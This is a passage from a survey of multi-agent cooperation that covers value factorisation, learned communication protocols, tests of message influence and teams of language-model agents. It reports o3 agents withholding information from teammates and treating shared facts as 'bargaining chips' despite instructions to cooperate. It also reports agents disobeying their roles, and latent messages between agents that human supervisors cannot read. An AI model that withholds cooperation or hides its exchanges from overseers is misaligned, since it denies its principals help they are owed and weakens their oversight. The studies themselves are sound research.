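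Agents can choose correctly even when their value table is wrong, as *MAVEN* (2019) points out. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) works out what an idealised QMIX would learn if it knew the true reward for every pair of actions and minimised the total squared error. If two agents earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the closest fit assigns 1 to one matching pair and 1/3 to the other three pairs. The agents still choose a matching pair and earn 1, even though the other three values are wrong.

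With three actions each, the choice itself can be wrong. Suppose the rewards are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| **Second** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Third** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

To rate the best pair highest, QMIX must rank the first action above the others for both agents. The closest fit with that ranking assigns 6 to the best pair and −6 to the other eight, with a squared error of $8\times6^2=288$. If QMIX instead ranks the first action lowest, it can assign −8.4 to the five pairs that include it and the correct 0 to the rest, which lowers the error to $14.4^2+4\times3.6^2=259.2$. QMIX therefore learns the second fit, and the agents choose a pair with a payoff of 0. More data or computing power would not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge.

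Rashid and colleagues use the same table with 8 in place of 6 and give a fit that rates the best pair at −12. That fit is not the closest one. Its error is 400, while assigning 8 to the best pair and −6 to the others has an error of 288 and leads to the right choice. Their general claim is correct, as the version with 6 shows, but the penalties have to be large enough relative to the best reward. *MAVEN* also proves that QMIX learns a suboptimal joint action in a family of games with three or more actions per agent. In some games, more exploration even lowers QMIX's chance of finding the best action within a fixed training time.

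Rashid and colleagues address this by giving some errors less weight. In the example, if errors on every pair except the best count for a tenth as much, the correct fit's error drops to 28.8, which is lower than the error of any fit that rates another pair as high as the best one. They proved that a suitable weight exists for any reward table. The best pair isn't known in advance, so the method also learns a second, unrestricted estimate of the joint values. One version gives full weight to any joint action that QMIX currently underestimates. In a predator-prey task that ordinary QMIX could not solve, the weighted versions did much better. The agents still act separately after training, so a silent team could always have carried out the better policy, and the obstacle was in how QMIX learned.

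### One policy for every agent

Sharing one network can also rule out good joint policies when agents with identical observations need different roles. In the XOR game, if both agents choose action 1 with probability $p$, their expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to any even number of agents, $n$. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. With one policy for everyone, the expected reward is

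$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$$

With a common policy, the expected reward is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Agents with separate policies can earn the best possible reward, which is 1. Ten agents with a common policy would therefore get at most about 0.2% of that.

The game is an extreme case because the agents observe nothing that distinguishes them. Adding a label to each agent's input would solve that problem. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) report in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even with labels, agents with different abilities or goals can interfere with each other's training. Fu and colleagues found that separate policies, or a shared policy with agent-specific inputs, improved PPO in many StarCraft and football scenarios. This result is harder to reconcile with the benchmarks described earlier, where sharing one network raised average scores. The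 benefit of sharing seems to depend on how different the agents' roles need to be.

### Improving one agent at a time

Agents with separate policies can reach more joint policies, but their simultaneous updates can conflict, as they did for the two robots at the passage. In one game that Zhong and colleagues describe, each agent switches to the action that looks better to it, and the team gets the lowest possible reward.

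Kuba and colleagues built a training method on taking turns. It rests on a formula that splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

$$A(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_j(a_j\mid a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

Each part measures what agent $j$'s action adds, given what the agents before it have chosen. Unlike QMIX's condition, the formula holds for any team reward. If the agents update in order and each one's part is positive, the team improves. Kuba and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the method never makes the team worse. Zhong and colleagues proved that a broader family of such methods converges to a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, the methods' advantage over existing ones grew as the agents became more different.

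The order in which agents update can slow learning when success depends on all of them. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) gives an example in which the agents earn the top reward of 1.5 only if they all choose action 1 at once. Agents early in the order soon receive signals to change, but a later agent sees a benefit only if all those before it have chosen correctly. The paper's method divides a joint limit on policy change among the agents instead of giving each the same limit, which speeds up convergence.

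A team guaranteed to reach an equilibrium can still stop at a poor one. When both agents in the climbing game choose at random, they earn −3.44 on average, so the best pair has an advantage of 14.44. The formula splits this into −2.89 for A's choice of $a_0$ and 17.33 for B's reply. A goes first and considers only its own part, so it chooses $a_2$, which has an advantage of 7.11. If each agent then makes its best reply in turn, B chooses $b_1$, A chooses $a_1$, and the team stops at a payoff of 7. A single controller, like the one Lyu and colleagues tested, avoids this because it compares the nine pairs directly.

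## What changes when agents learn what to say?

In the climbing game, the message "I will choose $a_0$" helps only if both agents link it to the same action. For networks that start with random weights, a symbol has no meaning until they learn to use it. Developers can train messages and actions together on the same team reward, which lets the agents develop their own signaling code.

### Two ways to train a message

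*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods for teams that can send a few bits at each step.

RIAL (Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning) treats sending a message as another kind of action. Each agent has one set of Q-values for its moves and another for its messages. If the team does well after a message, the value of that message rises. The sender learns whether the result was good, but not how the receiver interpreted the message.

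DIAL gives the sender more detailed feedback. During training, the sender outputs a real number $m$, which goes directly into the receiver's network. The receiver calculates the error $L$ in its own value estimates, and the trainer traces that error back through the channel to the sender's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}$$

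The factor $\partial L/\partial m$ shows whether a slightly higher or lower number would have reduced the receiver's error. RIAL has no equivalent.

After training, DIAL's agents send a 1 if $m$ is positive and a 0 otherwise. To prepare them for this, DIAL adds random noise to $m$ during training and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The noise hides small differences, so the sender learns to use clearly high or clearly low values. Foerster and colleagues found this noise essential.

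DIAL needs a trainer with access to both networks. RIAL can work with independent learners that receive a common reward.

### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a well-known riddle. Every day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the switch is on or off, may change it, and may announce that all the prisoners have visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true, but they are all executed if it is false. They can communicate only through the switch, which carries a one-bit message to the next visitor.

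The team received 1 for a true announcement, −1 for a false one and 0 if nobody made one in time. With three prisoners and six days, there is a 74% chance that all three visit the room. If they ignore the switch and always make the announcement on the last day, their average reward is $0.74-0.26=0.48$.

Prisoners trained with DIAL learned to use the switch to count how many of them had visited. From the third day on, one position meant that one prisoner had visited, and the other meant that two had. A prisoner who arrives for the first time and sees the signal for two knows that everyone has visited. A team that follows this code never makes a false announcement and earns 0.74 on average, as much as it could earn if every prisoner knew the full state.

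With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL learned much faster than RIAL when the agents shared one network. With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has $4^{88572}$ possible policies. DIAL with a shared network did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. An earlier paper on the riddle, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), shows communication beginning after about 3,500 episodes, when the prisoners started to do better than a team with a disabled switch and passed the score for always announcing on the last day.

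In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. RIAL failed to learn, while DIAL's agents developed a binary code for the digits. Foerster and colleagues decoded DIAL's messages in both tasks by recording 1,000 episodes and comparing the messages with what the agents had seen. This was feasible because the tasks were small and each message was a single bit.

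### Why learning to talk is hard

A speaker gains nothing from sending useful messages if the listener ignores them, and a listener gains nothing from attending to random ones. Suppose a speaker sees a fair coin and sends one bit, and the listener must name the side that landed up. The bit is correct with probability $\tfrac12+x$, and the listener follows it with probability $\tfrac12+y$. The team wins with probability

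$$V=\tfrac12+2xy$$

The slope of $V$ is $2y$ for the speaker and $2x$ for the listener. If $x$ and $y$ are both zero, both slopes are zero and neither agent learns. In this game, a small accidental change in either $x$ or $y$ is enough to start both agents learning.

But suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The listener can win 70% of rounds by always naming heads, and should name tails after a "tails" message only if the speaker's messages are more than 70% accurate. A speaker who is 60% accurate provides some information, but the listener does best to ignore it. The speaker then has no incentive to become more accurate.

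Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this trap can arise whenever a task has a single best policy without communication. Rewarding random exploration during training makes the trap worse because it pushes the speaker's messages toward randomness. DIAL has an advantage because the listener's value estimates may respond slightly to a message even when its choice of action does not, and the gradient passes this information to the speaker.

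Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's approach and added two training objectives. The signalling objective encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations. It is based on the mutual information between the message $m$ and the speaker's history $x$,

$$I(m;x)=H(m)-H(m\mid x)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures unpredictability. This is high when the speaker uses all its symbols but tends to send the same one in the same situation. Maximising it directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues set a moderate target for $H(m\mid x)$. The listening objective encourages the listener to act differently from how it would act without messages.

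Both objectives are meant to give the other agent something to learn from. Neither specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of satisfying them do not help with the task. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which agents learned to communicate usefully. In one task, the speaker and listener each saw a digit and the listener had to give the sum. In the other, one agent could easily find treasure but not reach it, while its partner could reach it but had to search slowly.

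| Added objective | Sum of digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, the listening objective first increased the speaker's potential gain from communicating, and the listener's rose later. With the signalling objective, the listener's potential gain rose first. This supports the explanation that each agent needs the other to start.

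Many teams still settled on a limited code. In a typical treasure hunt, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. If it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three.

### Testing whether messages matter

Agents can send informative messages that no other agent uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on games with new random payoffs in every round. Each agent had its own reward, and the two agents' interests only partly overlapped.

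An agent's messages can predict its own next actions without influencing the agent that receives them. Lowe and colleagues trained agents to communicate, then repeated the training with every message replaced by a random symbol before it arrived. The messages agents sent still predicted their actions. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without. The agents' rewards also stayed about the same. In tests of agents trained with real messages, changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

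The correlation arose because the same hidden layers produced an agent's action and its message, so situations that called for different actions also tended to produce different messages. This happened even when the output layer for messages was untrained. With separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receivers had little need for the messages because they could see both agents' payoffs and predict each other's actions from those.

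Researchers therefore need to know what each test can show:

- Training one team with a channel and another without it shows whether the channel improves results. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) warns that the channel's extra network capacity may help agents learn even if they do not communicate.
- Blocking the messages of a trained team can make it fail because its networks have never seen blank messages, even if the real ones contained nothing useful.
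- Comparing messages with the sender's observations or actions tests only signalling.
- Changing a message while keeping everything else the same tests listening.

Lowe and colleagues based a measure on the last of these tests, the causal influence of communication (CIC). For each situation $t$, they calculate how likely the listener would be to choose each action $a$ after each possible message $m$. They then average the mutual information over $T$ situations:

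$$\mathrm{CIC}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big[H_t(a)-H_t(a\mid m)\big]$$

Here $H_t(a)$ is how unpredictable the listener's action is in situation $t$ to someone who has not seen the message, and $H_t(a\mid m)$ is how unpredictable it is to someone who has.

If the listener goes left 90% of the time after one message and 10% of the time after another, equally common message, the influence is 0.53 bits. The influence is zero if the listener goes left equally often after either message.

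Researchers should calculate a message's influence separately for each situation. Suppose a robot truthfully announces which corridor it will take. Its partner should follow it in half the situations and take the other corridor in the rest. When all the situations are pooled, the announcement does not predict the partner's choice, even though the partner relies on it every time.

Eccles and colleagues also tested their treasure hunters by replacing the finder's messages with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the partner then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

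High influence does not prove that messages are useful, since a listener could be reacting to noise. Influence can also change during training. In a simulated navigation task, *Mastering emergent language* (2019) found that a guide's messages strongly affected a learner's moves at first but affected them less as the learner became more confident.

### A language that fits one partner

Independent learners can develop a language from a common reward alone. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to collect items on a five-by-five grid. Each agent saw the score of only one of two items, and both agents had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They could not see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step. They shared no network weights and had no central critic.

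Agents succeeded in 98.7% of episodes with their training partners. But when Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent with a copy of itself, the success rate fell to 6.5%. Each agent had learned to send messages in one code and interpret its partner's messages in another, so it could not interpret its own.

Adding a third agent and mixing the pairs during training raised agents' success rate with copies of themselves to 94.4%. Letting two agents also practise with their own copies raised it to 96.8%. In a larger experiment, 15 agents trained only with their neighbours in a ring and with copies of themselves. Their success declined gradually with distance around the ring, as their languages became less similar.

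People could partly decode these languages with a simple classifier, which predicted the items' positions and scores from an agent's sequence of symbols better than chance. In another game, the messages also contained information about when items had appeared.

### Messages without a common reward

When agents have separate rewards, a speaker may have no reason to help the listener, and may gain by misleading it if their interests conflict. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case without direct conflict. Two agents each chose left or right, earning 1 for the correct side and losing 0.1 for the wrong one. Only one agent could see which side was correct, and it gained nothing by telling the other.

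Without communication, the informed agent can earn 1 and the other averages 0.45 by guessing, for a total of 1.45. Agents that treated messages as rewarded actions did no better than silent agents. Yoshida and Taniguchi instead trained each agent's messages to maximise

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_i(x_i\mid\mathbf{m})\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_i(m_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(m_i)\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ generates agent $i$'s message $m_i$ from its observation $x_i$, and $P_i$ is trained to reconstruct that observation from all the agents' messages, $\mathbf{m}$. The KL term keeps the distribution of messages close to a fixed one in which every symbol is equally likely. Each agent still learns its actions from its own reward.

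The pair's total reward approached the maximum of 2, about the same as when both agents could see everything. Replacing the messages with random or blank ones lowered the reward significantly. When Yoshida and Taniguchi gave the agents a common reward instead, treating messages as actions also worked, but the agents learned more slowly and their final score was lower.

In this method, the sender shares information because its designers gave it an objective to do so. It describes what it sees whether or not the receiver needs to know. If it has many things to report and only a few symbols, it could fill its messages with irrelevant details.

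### Asking a language model to design the messages

Developers can also choose the content of messages before training the team. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) presented LMAC, a method in which a language model writes the protocol as computer code. They gave the model a description of the task and of what each agent could see. They then measured how well each agent could reconstruct the full state with the help of the messages, and the model used the results to revise its code twice.

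In one StarCraft task, an observer unit had to guide ten others to an enemy. The original protocol sent the enemy's position relative to the observer, but the other units did not know where the observer was. The first revision added information about the observer's location. The second added a fixed reference point and labels for the units that each agent could see. Across the communication tasks, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the original protocol to 77.8% with the first revision and 82.9% with the second.

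Bae and colleagues also tested LMAC on StarCraft battles with randomly varied armies. The table shows win rates in percent for three types of army.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Sharing all observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC, which learns how much weight to give each message | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
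| QMIX with the full state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |

In theory, sharing all observations is optimal when sending messages carries no penalty. In these tests, agents that shared everything did much worse than agents that sent no messages, probably because they had too much input to learn from in the time available. LMAC outperformed agents that received the full state, but only by about as much as results varied between runs.

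People can read LMAC's code to see what information the agents send. It is harder to see how the messages affect an agent's decisions, because each agent compresses the messages it receives into a learned internal representation.

### Exchanging internal representations

Language models normally have to turn their internal calculations into words before another model can use them. *Beyond tokens* estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits, while one of the internal vectors behind it can carry about 40,000. These figures measure capacity, and much of the vector may be irrelevant to the receiver.

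In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to work with each other's internal data. Their method, DiffMAS, uses the key-value cache, in which a model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. Each agent adds to a shared cache, and the last agent uses the cache to write an answer. The training uses examples with known answers instead of a team reward.

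The table compares DiffMAS with teams that communicate in text, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Text, no added training | Text, same training examples | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense and science) | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

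On AIME 2024, training on the same examples accounts for the whole gain. DiffMAS did better on the other three tests, although its lead on AIME 2025 was only two of 30 questions. The text team's model trained alone, while DiffMAS trained on the team's shared cache, so the comparison does not show whether the gain came from the cache or from training as a team.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the earlier agents learn about what to send. In its equations, gradients pass through every agent, but in its overview of the procedure, only the last agent's added weights are updated. If only the last agent changes, the team learns to interpret messages but not to write them.

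People cannot read a cache directly. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines text with internal messages, found that internal messages about similar subjects formed clusters. Agents also paid attention to each other's internal messages, but the paper cautions that this does not prove a causal effect.

Other researchers have adapted the earlier tests to these channels. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) measures signalling, listening and causal influence by changing one model's internal data just before it enters another model. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that write by repeatedly refining a whole draft, and replaces the sender's message while keeping the receiver's context and draft unchanged. These tests can show that a message affects the receiver even if nobody knows what the message means.

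According to *Beyond tokens*, developers have mostly settled on a compromise in which agents use text where people need to oversee them, such as for final answers and justifications, and internal representations for intermediate exchanges. A human supervisor can then read a team's conclusions but not the exchanges that led to them.

### From messages to silence

Agents can also use messages as a temporary aid while they learn. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, developed a method called TACO that starts training with messages and ends without them. At first, each agent receives a summary $v_i$ of its teammates' internal states. It also learns to produce an estimate $\hat v_i$ of that summary from its own history. The agent acts on a mixture of the two:

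$$\tilde v_i=\alpha v_i+(1-\alpha)\hat v_i$$

During training, the weight $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the agent comes to rely on its own estimate. Training also adjusts the summaries to make them easier to predict.

Li and colleagues tested TACO in six StarCraft battles. Teams trained with TACO played without exchanging messages, but did about as well as a version of QMIX that kept exchanging them, and sometimes better. In the hardest battles, standard methods without communication did poorly.

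An agent can reconstruct only what its own history gives it clues about. For example, if it sees a teammate retreat, it may infer that an enemy is nearby. But in the two-coin game, no amount of training would let an agent work out its partner's coin from its own.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues measured how much agents can learn from watching each other. They used episodes in which both items had high scores, so that neither agent could identify the better one alone. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Without messages, agents succeeded 60% of the time if they could see each other and 40% if they could not. Movements can therefore partly replace messages, but people must then work out from the agents' behaviour what they are telling each other.

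## How well do language-model agents cooperate when they can only talk?

Language models already share a language and have learned many habits of human teamwork. If one agent writes "I'll fix the login page", the others can infer that they should work on something else. A developer can therefore form a team by writing instructions, without training the agents together.

### How a prompted team works

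Each agent in such a team is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of events. Many agents also have tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An ordinary program passes messages between them. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, published the full instructions for one team, which worked like this:

1. The program gives an agent a text with its goal, its current tasks, the information it holds, a directory of what the others hold, its messages, and its own past actions and notes.
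2. The model replies with a list of actions, such as writing to one teammate, writing to everyone or submitting finished work. It can also add private notes.
3. The program carries out the actions, delivers the messages and gives the next agent its turn.

The model's weights do not change during this process, so an agent can learn about its teammates only from the text it receives.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements for who talks to whom in a team. Independent agents work separately, and a program combines their results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and collects it. In a decentralised team, the agents write to each other directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. Many teams also share a forum, a code repository or a database, so that an agent can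 look up what the others have done. With more contact, one agent's mistake, such as an invented fact, can spread to the rest of the team, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*.

These teams are communication-only in the sense that nobody trained the agents together for the task. But a commercial model may already have learned to delegate to subagents or use other agents' reports during its training, and developers rarely disclose how much practice at teamwork it had. "Communication-only" is therefore a matter of degree here, and a team's success does not prove that talk alone produced it.

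### When helping is free

Yadav and colleagues tested cooperation under very easy conditions. Ten copies of one model played a 20-round game, with 100 pieces of information divided among them at the start. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could send unlimited messages and kept a copy of everything they shared. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, but all had instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

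The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so the team can finish about

$$10\times2\times\tfrac{20}{2}=200$$

tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204 on average.

A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to help or that they played badly. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent every useful request, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

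| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 95% when a program answered its requests, which shows that it could ask for information and submit tasks. But it scored only 15% when its job was to answer requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests but was poor at making them.

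The agents' private notes support this explanation for o3. A keyword search found words about withholding and bargaining in 39% of its notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions helped other models more, raising GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157.

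The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program sent the requests, although an unwilling agent should do no better in the normal game. Its notes almost never mentioned withholding. With requests automated, it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, compared with 95% in the normal game. Perhaps the number of requests distracted it. Even o3 submitted only 45% of its ready tasks in the normal game, which withholding cannot explain. The test therefore does not separate unwillingness from incompetence as clearly as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

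The experiment showed no correlation between a model's general ability and its score, but with only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, it could easily have missed one. It also showed that an instruction to cooperate, a common language and free messages are not always enough for agents to cooperate well, even when no agent has anything to lose by helping.

### Facts that stay private

In Yadav and colleagues' game, a public directory showed the agents what their teammates knew. Without one, an agent has to recognise for itself that a fact is worth mentioning. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this problem in human groups. For example, all four members of a hiring panel might know the same two strengths of candidate A, while each knows a different strength of candidate B. Each member knows two strengths of A and one of B, but together they know four of B and still only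 two of A.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of this kind with Claude models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only between 17% and 36% of the time in groups running the other models, which is worse than deciding by a single coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

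The groups did not share everything they knew, although messages were free and full sharing is the best policy in theory. For a group to succeed, an agent must recognize that its own fact matters, and the others must give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Anthropic also found that some models too readily believed an informant that lied, so making agents quicker to trust a lone dissenter would not be a safe remedy.

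Discussion can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed team discussions on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. Most failed because the agents corrected errors poorly or made poor group decisions, and isolated mistakes in the first round mattered less. Many problems appeared just after the agents first read each other's answers. The sample contained only failures, so it does not show how often discussion helps.

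Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a simple model of how a group's accuracy changes. Suppose that after reading the other answers, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $u$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $v$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right, one round of discussion changes that share by

$$(1-p)\,u-p\,v$$

on average. This is positive only if $p$ is below $u/(u+v)$. With $u=0.3$ and $v=0.1$, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. The model assumes that $u$ and $v$ stay the same however many teammates are right. Real agents may be swayed more by a large majority, which would make a correct minority harder to preserve.

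### Dividing a large job

Agents depend less on each other when they can work on separate parts of a problem. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and received the same prompt. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

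With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens each. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 each. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability.

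The experiment does not show that talking made the search more efficient, because the team was also free to choose where to look. The team's agents used that freedom well by building tools and specialising in particular kinds of vulnerability. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so a developer could find more by using both.

Agents that build one program together depend on each other much more than agents that search for vulnerabilities, who can still find theirs if one agent misses its own. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that the team can merge into the main version.

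Larger teams merged a smaller fraction of their requests, and the drop was steepest for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high fraction of their requests while also doing substantial work on shared files.

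All the teams produced bad games that did not run at human speed and had confusing interfaces. Assigning roles in the prompt or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents avoided getting in each other's way, but not that they built something good.

Similar agents can also have trouble dividing the work. Models from the same family are good at matching each other's choices without communicating, but a team often needs its members to choose differently, as in the XOR game. In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each member of another team to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of project. They could have divided up the possibilities by message, but many worked on similar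 projects and ran into similar failures.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Language-model teams have also completed large projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in usage fees.

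A larger example is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing every step in a language that a computer can check. Anthropic published the first complete formalisation, written in Lean, in September 2026.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents later succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts or ask which unproved parts were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the project required proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

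In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second formalisation that used more general tools. A lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They submitted their proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. The developers chose a standard database partly because the model could already use one.

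| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher | A lead agent |
| Tools for coordination | Prove2Me | Database and code repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

Better teamwork explains at most part of the improvement. The November team also had a newer model, 47 proved lemmas from the September project, a list of 60 statements to prove, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Nobody tested how far a single agent could have got with the same number of tokens, though it would presumably have taken far longer.

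The task suits communication-only teams unusually well. The proof splits into thousands of statements, and an agent that has a statement and its definitions can often prove it without knowing how the rest of the project is going. Lean checks the result, so an agent can use a teammate's theorem without trusting the teammate. Everyone can see in the database which statements remain. In the fantasy game, by contrast, one agent's change could break another's work, and no program could check whether the game was enjoyable.

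### How teams break down

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 200 runs of seven team frameworks on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Six human experts read the transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and grouped the problems they found into 14 types. The types fall into three categories:

- **Specification problems (42%).** For example, agents disobeyed the task or their assigned role, repeated steps, lost the conversation history or did not recognise when to stop.
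- **Misalignment between agents (37%).** Agents failed to ask for clarification, withheld information, ignored what others told them, drifted away from the task or acted against their own reasoning.
- **Verification problems (21%).** Teams stopped too early, did not check the result properly or checked it wrongly.

The percentages show how often each category appeared, not how many failures it caused, since one run can contain several problems. The experts' agreement on the labels rose from 0.24 to 0.88 after several rounds of rewriting the definitions, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

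Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. They ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Cemri and colleagues expected many of the problems to persist in later models, because they attributed them more to how the teams were organised than to the agents' ability. Clearer roles and a different structure improved one system's results by 15.6%, but the system remained unreliable. Later evidence partly supports this view. The hidden-profile groups of 2026 still failed to pool their facts, and the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem stalled when agents lost track of the project. But Mythos 5 did far better than other models on the same hidden-profile task, so some coordination problems shrink as models change.

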